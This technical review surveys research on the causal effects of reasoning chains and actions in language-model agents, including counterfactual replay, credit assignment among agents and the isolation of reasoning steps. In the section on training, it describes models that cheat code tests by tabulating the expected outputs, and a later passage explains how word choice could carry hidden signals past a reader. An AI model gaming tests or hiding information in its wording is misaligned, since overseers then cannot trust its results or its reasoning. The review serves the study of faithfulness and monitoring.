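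The same distinction applies to an agent's written reasoning. *Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents* holds the evidence from the tools fixed and tests whether writing particular reasoning steps makes that evidence more likely to support the final answer. It compares the original chain with an edited chain and with no chain. This design leaves out any effect the reasoning has on which tools the agent calls, which may be most of its effect. *Project Ariadne* (2026) also edits single steps, and scores each edit as one minus the similarity in meaning between the old and new answers. Like the experiments that added mistakes to reasoning chains, it needs a comparison with unedited reruns.

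### Replaying the world

An experimenter can control every random draw behind an open-weight model's reasoning chain, but not the draws behind a customer's reply or a live website. Nobody can see how the same customer, in the same mood, would have replied to a different message, so effects that depend on both replies can again only be narrowed to a range. Hidden common causes also become possible again, such as a slow network that could make both a search and a later download fail.

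A simulated environment avoids these problems only if the experimenter saves its full state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with simulated tools that failed at random. They restored copies of 24 states and continued each run with fixed rules instead of a model. Five copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The copies had left out the current position in the stream of random numbers, and saving it removed every difference.

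The final grade was the same in every run because the rules retried each tool until it worked. Comparing only outcomes would have missed the problem, and so would comparing the copies with each other, so the copies have to be compared with the original run.

Models that a company hosts add their own randomness. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated identical requests with identical seeds on one such model, none of four comparable responses matched the original, while all 34 matched on a system they controlled. Many independent reruns can still give average total effects, provided the experimenter can restore the world each time, which is impossible if, for example, the agent has emailed a real customer.

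### Effects through another agent's decisions

When several agents act in turn, one agent's action may matter mainly because of how the others respond. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI recommends a treatment in each round, and a clinician accepts or overrides it. Suppose the AI recommended treatment C and the patient died, but the patient would have lived if the AI had recommended E. E may be the better treatment, or recommending it might have prompted the clinician to override the AI.

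Neither of the two obvious path-specific effects separates these explanations. In the first, the patient's condition develops as it did under C, and only the clinician sees the recommendation of E. A clinician who ignores the AI and takes over whenever the patient is in danger would then get no credit, because E never changes the patient's condition. The second lets E change the patient's condition and holds only the AI's later recommendations fixed, so a clinician who never overrides anything can get credit for the drug's effect.

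The agent-specific effect uses three runs, or worlds, with the same noise:

1. The AI recommends E, everything responds, and the analyst records the clinician's later actions.
2. The AI recommends C, everything responds, and the analyst records the AI's later actions.
3. The AI recommends C, the clinician takes the actions from world 1, and the AI takes its later actions from world 2.

The effect is the average outcome in world 3 minus the average outcome in world 2. The clinician responds to the state the patient would have been in under E, but the patient receives C in the first round unless the clinician overrides it. A path-specific effect compares only two worlds, so it cannot express this.

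The patient's condition after the first round is a recanting witness because it takes its E value when the clinician responds to it and its C value when it affects the outcome. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that the effect cannot be identified, even with experiments, when the outcome comes more than one step after the action.

They restore identification by assuming noise monotonicity. The analyst puts each variable's possible values in order, and assumes that a higher noise value never produces a lower value of the variable, whatever its causes are. The probability that X would be x under causes p and y under causes q is then

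max(0, min(P(X ≤ x | p), P(X ≤ y | q)) − max(P(X < x | p), P(X < y | q)))

This is the coupling that inverse-transform sampling produces when two runs share one random number, and the formula gives the overlap between the intervals between 0 and 1 that produce x and y. Any set of probabilities fits the assumption, so data from ordinary runs cannot support or contradict it. The weakness is again that the answer depends on the order of the values, and values such as antibiotics and ventilation have no obvious order, unlike a test's pass and fail.

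Triantafyllou and colleagues tested this in a simulation where they knew the right order. Some wrong orders caused large errors, but exactly reversing the right order caused only small ones. Those small errors should come only from sampling, because reversing the order mirrors every stretch and leaves the overlaps unchanged.

One study used a sepsis simulator to examine 9,197 alternative actions that would each have raised the patient's chance of survival by at least 0.8. As the clinician's trust in the AI rose, the effect through the clinician fell. It reached zero when the clinician never overrode the AI, though the path-specific effect was still positive. The pattern held for five other orders chosen at random, which supports the trend but doesn't establish the value for any single action.

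### Dividing an effect between the agents and the world

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group, splits the whole effect of an action on one finished run into a part through all later decisions and a part through the world. Here a0 is the actual action, a1 is the alternative, and B(a) is all the later actions that would follow a. All averages are over noise that could have produced the actual run.

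Total effect = E[Y(a1, B(a1))] − Y(a0, B(a0))

Part through the agents = E[Y(a0, B(a1))] − Y(a0, B(a0))

Part through the world = E[Y(a1, B(a1))] − E[Y(a0, B(a1))]

The two parts always add up to the total. In the paper, the second part is the negative of a "reverse state-specific effect", which is the change from going back to a0 in the world while the agents keep acting as if a1 had happened.

In an invented example, a searcher agent looks up a record, either in an archive (a0) or in a live database (a1), and a writer agent uses it for a report. The archive returns a complete record 50% of the time and the database 80% of the time. If the record is complete, the writer produces a full report and the searcher checks its figures. Otherwise the writer produces a summary and the searcher skips the check. In the actual run, the searcher used the archive, the record was incomplete, and the result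 scored 0 out of 10.

| Later actions | Score with an incomplete record | Score with a complete record |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, no check | 0 | 2 |
| Full report, no check | 3 | – |
| Summary, check | 1 | – |
| Full report, check | 6 | 10 |

Under noise monotonicity, any draw that gives a complete record from the archive also gives one from the database. Half of all draws give an incomplete record from the archive, and three-fifths of those (0.3/0.5) would have given a complete record from the database. So for those draws the expected score with the database is 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the total effect is 6.

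To calculate the part of the effect that goes through the agents, we keep the record incomplete but have both agents act as if they had used the database. This part is 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 points, which leaves 2.4 for the part that goes through the world. Triantafyllou and colleagues divide the agents' part using Shapley values, which average each agent's contribution over the possible orders of the agents' changes. The writer's change adds 3 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, while the searcher's adds 1 if first and 3 if second.

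| Share | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| The world (the record itself) | 0.6 × (10 − 6) | 2.4 |
| The writer | 0.6 × (3 + 5)/2 | 2.4 |
| The searcher's later check | 0.6 × (1 + 3)/2 | 1.2 |

As with copies of the prompt, the split depends on which is switched first. The formula switches the agents' actions first. The opposite order would attribute 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to the world and 4.8 to the agents.

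All these numbers depend on noise monotonicity. Without that assumption, we could say only that the database would have returned a complete record in somewhere between 60% and 100% of the cases where the archive did not, so the total effect on this run could be anywhere from 6 to 10 points. The average effect of switching to the database is easier to measure, since ordinary trials would show that it is 8 − 5 = 3 points. If both sources were part of a simulator that had saved its random draws, the experimenter could rerun this query with the same draws and see what the database would have returned.

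The method then divides the world's part among successive states. Each state's share is proportional to how much learning the noise there, in turn, reduces the variance of the difference between the two outcomes in the formula for that part. Suppose a run had two uncertain results, and learning the first removed 75% of the variance and learning the second removed the rest. Their shares of the 2.4 points would be 1.8 and 0.6. These shares measure where the uncertainty enters, which may not be where the influence passes. A state that always transmits the change in the same way gets no share, even if the whole effect passes through it. In a fully deterministic run, the method can't divide the world's part.

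In one simulated sepsis case, overriding the AI at step 10 would have had an 82% chance of saving the patient. About 37.4 of those 82 percentage points came through later decisions and 44.6 through the patient's condition, nearly all of it at step 13. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician who could not have predicted the AI's responses should bear 73.5% of the blame, a figure that excludes the AI's share of the effect.

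Another test used a language model as a planner that told two simulated robots which objects to collect and where to take them. The researchers made one robot pick up a green object instead of a pink one, and the planner responded by sending it to a different destination. The planner's share of the effect was still zero, because its instructions make no difference to the outcome once the robot's later moves are fixed. The method would assign a zero share to any agent that only instructs others, which is a serious limitation for systems in which one model plans and others act.

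### Keeping the meaning of an action

To ask what an agent would have done in another situation, one could reuse the sampling noise behind its text, as in the Gumbel-max counterfactuals for reasoning chains. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, argue that this can mislead because the same token can mean different things in different situations. In their example, an agent in a text adventure meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the alternative situation it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. The probabilities here are invented:

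| Option | Forest | Jungle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Face the bear, 0.3 | A cautious action, 0.1 |
| 2 | Hide, 0.5 | Face the lion, 0.6 |
| 3 | Run away, 0.2 | A cautious action, 0.3 |

With shared Gumbel noise for the tokens, an agent's caution in hiding from the bear becomes evidence that it would be reckless with the lion. The probability that it would face the lion is 0.95, up from 0.6 for an agent about which nothing is known.

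Pona and colleagues classify the actions by meaning first:

1. Work out which noise could have led to the observed category of action, such as "cautious".
2. Use that noise to find the probability of each category in the new situation.
3. Choose an action within the category according to the model's ordinary probabilities.

With Gumbel noise for the two categories, the probability of facing the lion falls to 0.43. The method needs only samples from the model, so it works without access to the weights.

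In one experiment, the researchers altered GPT2-XL's internal states so that it wrote biographies of women instead of men. The most likely profession changed in 40% of cases with token-level noise and 4% with the new method. When they changed a word in the prompts of Reddit comments, the emotion changed in 32% to 37% of cases with token-level noise and 2% to 5% with the new method. The new method's advantage was smaller when a second model chose the categories.

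These rates are low partly because the method links the categories in the two situations, and the score counts how often the category changes. Pona and colleagues also prove that averaging over the noise gives back the model's ordinary probabilities. Their method is therefore another coupling, one that links meanings instead of tokens. Someone who wants to know what an agent's disposition implies elsewhere will usually prefer to link meanings. But the categories have to suit the question. The categories "cautious" and "reckless" would not help explain why the agent hid instead of running.

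### Finding the step that caused a failure

In most work on agent failures, a person or a model reads the log and names the decisive mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tested language models on this task, using logs from multi-agent systems. Models that read the whole log at once named the responsible agent in 51% to 55% of cases, but the right step in only 4% to 14%. Models that read one step at a time named the right step in 7% to 26% of cases. Newer models may do better, but these scores measure agreement with another reader's opinion, and neither reader has seen what would have happened if the step had been different.

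Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, compared such opinions with reruns. They took 47 failed runs of a coding agent, rebuilt the files as they had been at many points, and let the agent continue repeatedly from each point, for about 331 continuations per run. This gives the chance of success after each step, as in the resampling experiments on reasoning chains, but with the files restored as well as the text. Replay worked for 70 of 94 runs and failed for the others because they printed values that changed every time.

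Four judges gave 162 labels for the first mistake in these runs:

| Position of the label | Labels |
|---|---|
| Before the largest drop in the chance of success | 67 |
| At the largest drop | 7 |
| After it, while success was still possible | 45 |
| After the chance of success had become negligible | 43 |

At 66% of the labelled steps, the measured chance of success did not fall. Restarting the agent at a point chosen from the measurements raised its expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting it at a step a judge had labelled lowered it slightly. Two of the judges found mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs.

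Shen and colleagues say that 81% of the labels mark symptoms, but only 54% come after the largest drop. The rest of the 81% are earlier steps with no measured drop, so they can't be symptoms of a loss that hadn't happened yet. Small drops are also easy to miss with 16 reruns on each side. A true drop from 55% to 45% would show up as no drop about a third of the time.

The measurements compare each step with what the agent usually does at that point. If an agent misreads the same file in every run, its chance of success is low from the start and doesn't fall when it misreads the file again. A judge who names that step has still found a real mistake, and correcting it might fix the agent. The reruns are a better guide than the judge to when to restart this agent, but that is a separate question from what to correct.

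*CausalFlow* (2026) tests whether correcting a step would turn a failed run into a success. It has a model propose several replacements for the step, runs the agent on from each, and counts the step as responsible if any of those runs succeeds. This can blame harmless steps, because a new run may succeed by chance. If the agent had a 20% chance of success on each retry, five useless replacements would produce at least one success 67% of the time.

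*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) removes this error with a placebo. In a simulated back office for an online shop, a model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The score is the agent's success rate after the replacement minus its success rate after the placebo, which repeats the original action at the same step. On 62 failures that recurred reliably, the best of 13 models scored 51.3 percentage points, though no difference between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the failures could not be repaired by any model.

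Their test also exposes the shortcut of always naming the last step. They cite a finding that this agrees with the labels in 67% to 96% of cases on existing benchmarks, but in their own test, forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a successful repair need not be at the original cause. For example, an agent that reads an outdated refund policy early on can still succeed if someone shows it the current one just before it pays.

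Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, redraws steps from the agent's own probabilities instead of writing corrections. This can give credit to irrelevant early steps, like the coin flip in Mahale's example of the retrieval and the tool call. Shah therefore blames the latest step whose effect is still distinguishable from zero. In that example, the step this rule selects depends on the number of reruns. Redrawing the tool call lowers the average outcome only from 1 to 0.95. With a handful of reruns, that drop is too small to detect and the rule selects the retrieval. With a few dozen, it would usually select the tool call, although the retrieval matters far more. The before-and-after comparison used for reasoning chains avoids this. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a similar approach for messages between agents, in which the experimenter fixes the history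 before a message and samples alternatives from the agent that sent it.

Another strategy is to create failures whose cause is known in advance. *ReCast* (2026) uses a benchmark called Who&When Pro, whose makers inserted one error into each of many successful runs and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed. These interventions show that the inserted error was enough to make each run fail, so the labels are much firmer than a judge's opinion. But agents might never make these errors themselves, and a method that learns to find them may be learning to spot inserted text.

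## Chains built so that steps can be separated

Every step in an ordinary chain can depend on everything before it, so the effects of separate routes through the chain are hard to measure. A developer can build a system that lacks some of these dependencies. The model can write each step in a fresh context that contains only the inputs it needs, or it can write one continuous text with attention masked so that some tokens can't attend to others.

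### Which arrows to remove

In the two-step graph, S1 is a recanting witness because the paths H → S1 → Y and H → S1 → S2 → Y both begin with the arrow H → S1. The entries in the table depend on the assumptions of separate noise and no hidden common causes.

| Arrows removed | Routes left | Sets of routes | Sets with identified effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| H → Y | 3 | 8 | 4 |
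| H → S2 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| H → S2 and H → Y | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| S1 → S2 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| S1 → Y | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| H → S2, H → Y and S1 → Y | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Hiding the prompt from S2 and the answer forces all of the prompt's influence through S1. But S1 is still a recanting witness if S2 and the answer both depend on it directly. Removing either arrow out of S1 solves the problem, because each remaining route from the prompt to the answer then starts with its own arrow. An experimenter can measure each route by sending a hinted copy of the prompt along some of these arrows and an unhinted copy along the others.

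The same rule works for longer chains. If each step feeds into only one later step, or only into the answer, there are no recanting witnesses. The experimenter can then measure how much of the hint's influence passes through any step by giving the hinted prompt to that step and everything that feeds into it, and the plain prompt to the rest. A step that feeds into two later steps, or into a later step and the answer, can be a recanting witness. For example, if one step finds a train's speed and two later steps use it, the speed is a recanting witness whenever the hint can affect it.

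In the last row of the table, the steps form a single line, and each depends only on the one before. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) uses this structure for models that reason before choosing a physical action, such as a driving manoeuvre. The structure lets the researchers check each link separately. They call this limited dependence a strong assumption, since each step has to summarise everything relevant that came earlier. It also means that the prompt's whole effect passes through every step, so the effect can't be divided among them.

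A model can learn to rely on such a summary even if nobody removes any arrows. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), small models trained from scratch reasoned in a series of hidden vectors. The last vector alone was enough to keep accuracy high. But when the models predicted the answer, only about half of the first layer's attention went to that vector, so they could still have used other routes.

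### Sub-questions in separate contexts

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested an early version of this idea:

1. The model reads the question and lists simpler sub-questions, some of which refer to the answers of others.
2. It answers each sub-question that doesn't depend on another, in a context without the original question.
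3. It revises the list using those answers, and repeats the process until it has what it needs.
4. It reads the original question together with all the sub-questions and their answers, and gives a final answer.

They compared this with an ordinary chain and with sub-questions that the model wrote and answered in a single context. The test used 1,200 multiple-choice questions and a model with the same base as Claude 1.3.

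| Measure | Ordinary chain | Sub-questions, one context | Sub-questions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Sensitivity to cutting the chain short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to added mistakes | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy with a biased prompt (percentage points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Accuracy was 4.2 percentage points lower with separate contexts than with an ordinary chain. The model scored 79.7% when it saw worked examples but wrote no reasoning, so the method kept about a third of the accuracy gained from written reasoning.

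Most of the increase in sensitivity to mistakes came from the question-and-answer format, since the increase appeared even when all the questions and answers were in one context. The other two improvements came from the separate contexts. In a single context, the format made the model more vulnerable to biased prompts, such as prompts where the user suggests an answer.

This method leaves many causal arrows in place. The final step takes the original question as input, so the prompt can still affect the answer directly. It also takes every sub-answer as input, so any sub-answer that a later sub-question uses can be a recanting witness.

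*Causal Chain of Thought* (Gjoreski, 2026) isolates the steps more systematically. Its method, CausalCoT, arranges the sub-questions in a graph, and the model answers each sub-question in a context that contains only the steps on which that sub-question directly depends. The causal sensitivity of intermediate steps was on average 12 percentage points higher than with the strongest competing method, and up to 21 points higher. Gjoreski describes the accuracy as competitive, which could still mean a loss like the 4.2 points in the earlier experiment.

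Some of the rise in sensitivity follows from the design. If a number is available to a later step only from a sub-answer, changing that sub-answer is much more likely to change the result. The rise is therefore good evidence that isolation removes other sources of the number, but not that the model reasons better. It is still useful in practice, because correcting one sub-answer has predictable effects on the steps that depend on it.

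A model still has to read the whole problem to write the sub-questions. If a hint can change several of them at once, the list of sub-questions is a recanting witness. To find the effect through one sub-question alone, an experimenter would have to combine its hinted version with unhinted versions of the others. When the model samples the lists, the result can depend on which hinted list the experimenter pairs with which unhinted one. The experimenter can avoid this by using the same list with and without the hint, but the measured effect then excludes any influence the hint has on which questions the model asks.

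### Letting a program do the steps

Since about 2022, researchers have also had models write programs or formal statements, which an interpreter or solver then runs. Like the external tool that Somov and colleagues used, the interpreter or solver receives only what the model writes, so the prompt has no direct effect on the result. Its rules are known exactly, so an analyst can change one line and compute the effect.

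Unlike using separate contexts, this restriction can make a system more accurate. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Yiu, 2026) tested models on a task that requires keeping track of a changing state. Models that used tools scored 76% to 94%, while models that relied on written chains scored 17% to 42%.

The clean graph covers only how the program runs. The model writes the program like any other text, so an early line can influence later lines even if they never use its value. A comment has no effect when the program runs, but it may have led the model to write the line that produced the answer. The model could also work out the answer internally and write a program that only prints it. The solver's graph would then assign all the credit to that line and omit the reasoning behind it.

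### Hiding the question from the answer

A less drastic option is to let the model write its chain normally and restrict only what it reads when answering. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) masks the question when the model answers but leaves the answer options visible. It first fine-tunes the model to base its answers on the chain, using examples in which the question is missing or misleading, or the chain supports a different answer. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B on the ARC-Easy science questions.

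| Version | Accuracy | Answer changed when dots replaced the chain | Answer changed when the question changed but the chain stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.2% | 4.2% | 35.8% |
| Fine-tuning only | 94.6% | 7.8% | 23.0% |
| Mask only | 93.4% | 61.0% | 1.8% |
| Both | 94.4% | 63.6% | 0.2% |

The mask caused most of the change. It did not lower accuracy here, but the mask alone lowered accuracy by 1.8 points on a harder set of science questions. The 61.0% doesn't measure how much the original model relied on its chain. With the question hidden and the chain replaced by dots, the model had little information besides the answer options, so many answers were bound to change.

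On StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions, the full method increased the question's direct effect in two of the three models, including Llama, where it rose from 38.2% to 48.0%. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues did not mask the statement that the model had to judge, even though the answer depended on that part of the question.

### Weakening the arrow during training

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, try to make models rely less on the direct route without blocking it when the model is in use. They work with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses, a checker scores them, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring responses more likely. They tried four changes to the update:

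| Variant | Change to the update | Result when repairing code |
|---|---|---|
| Update mask | Answer tokens can't attend to the prompt | The chain revealed cheating much more often |
| Gradient mask | Answer tokens read the prompt as usual, but the update doesn't directly reinforce that attention | The chain almost never revealed cheating |
| CoT gradient | Only tokens in the chain contribute directly to changes in the weights | The chain revealed cheating most consistently |
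| FACT | The prompt's internal states receive a distortion chosen to make the training task harder | The chain revealed cheating much more often |

In the code task, Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters had to fix programs to pass a set of visible tests. The models could cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. Under every method, the smaller model learned to pass nearly all the visible tests but passed only about 32% of the hidden ones. So none of the methods stopped the cheating, though three made it easier to see in the chain.

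A second task was arithmetic with a hint giving a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, a 1-billion-parameter model increasingly followed wrong hints but seldom mentioned the hint in its chain. All four variants made the hinted number appear in the chain much more often. This measure is imperfect because a chain that correctly works out the answer also contains the hinted number whenever the hint is right.

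Jia and colleagues therefore also changed the number in the prompt and the number in the chain separately. With ordinary training, answers became increasingly sensitive to the prompt's copy relative to the chain's. The update mask, gradient mask and CoT gradient kept the two sensitivities roughly balanced or made answers more sensitive to the chain's copy, while FACT had less consistent results. CoT gradient also gave clearly higher accuracy when the hint was wrong.

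In a third test, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems without hints, then added wrong hints afterwards. They used only CoT gradient, because the two masks needed too much computation. The model followed wrong hints about as often as one with ordinary training, but when it followed one, its chain reflected the hint about 90% of the time. That rate fell during ordinary training.

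The variants do not remove any arrows from the finished model's causal graph, since the model can still read the prompt while answering. Every route and recanting witness therefore remains. *CRoS* (2026) also leaves the graph unchanged. It uses scrambled chains to reward models whose answers depend on their reasoning.

Jia and colleagues also compared ways of measuring how much an answer depends on the chain. On questions where a hint changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases, compared with 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. A gradient-based measure, which estimates how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the chain, also indicated that Qwen depended more on its chain. Masking gave the opposite ranking, because preventing the model from using the chain when it answered changed Qwen's predictions less than DeepSeek's. Jia and colleagues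 attribute this to a bias in the masking measure. Both measures could also be right, since an answer can be sensitive to changes in the chain even if the model could have read the hint from the prompt instead.

### What a step can pass on besides its meaning

Removing an arrow doesn't guarantee that the remaining steps contain only what a reader sees in them, though developers sometimes describe these systems as transparent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that after they mask the question, the chain's internal states still hold information about it. When they instead deleted the question and had the model answer from the chain's text alone, accuracy was lower than with masking. This would be expected if the states contain something useful that the words lack, but the lower accuracy could also be because a chain with no question is an unusual input.

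When steps run in separate contexts, only text passes from one to the next, so internal states can't carry information between them. The choice of words still can. If a model has four natural ways to write "x = 7", its choice could indicate which of four answer options to pick, though a person would read the same statement each time. This can happen without any intention to hide something, as long as the prompt affects the wording and the wording affects later steps. The second condition is realistic, since paraphrasing a model's chain can change its answers.

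A developer can narrow this channel by passing on only a number or a choice from a fixed list. For longer steps, another model could paraphrase the text first, which would disrupt signals that depend on exact wording.

The wording of a sub-question can also pass on a hint's influence. Radhakrishnan and colleagues expect isolation to reduce bias only if the sub-questions don't contain the bias themselves. For example, "Why might option B be right?" would suggest option B even to a model that never sees the original prompt.

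### Whether the credit carries over

An effect identified in a restricted system may have a different value in the original model. In the earlier example where the second step copied the first and the answer was 1 if they disagreed, the effect along H → S1 → Y was somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7.

Suppose a developer now prevents the second step from reading the first, and the second step favours option B half the time. The first step favours B in 80% of runs with the hint and 50% without it. With or without the hint, the two steps disagree in half of runs, so the effect along H → S1 → Y is exactly 0. This value is correct for the new system but outside the possible range for the old one.

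Isolation can also exaggerate a step's importance by removing other ways to reach the answer. An ordinary model may be able to find the same fact in the prompt, or answer without using its chain at all. *When Chains of Thought Don’t Matter* (2026) measured how much answers depended on the chain and found scores near zero for many question-answering items, but as high as 0.56 for some logic problems. A system that hides the question would have to rely on its steps in both cases, so a high score there wouldn't show whether an ordinary model depends on its chain for the same problem.

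The credit is therefore most useful to someone who runs the restricted system for the actual task and accepts any loss of accuracy. To test whether it also applies to an ordinary model, someone could put the full question in that model's prompt, paste the isolated steps into its reply, change one step and let the model continue. If the answer changes much less than it did in the restricted system, the ordinary model has another way to reach the original answer.
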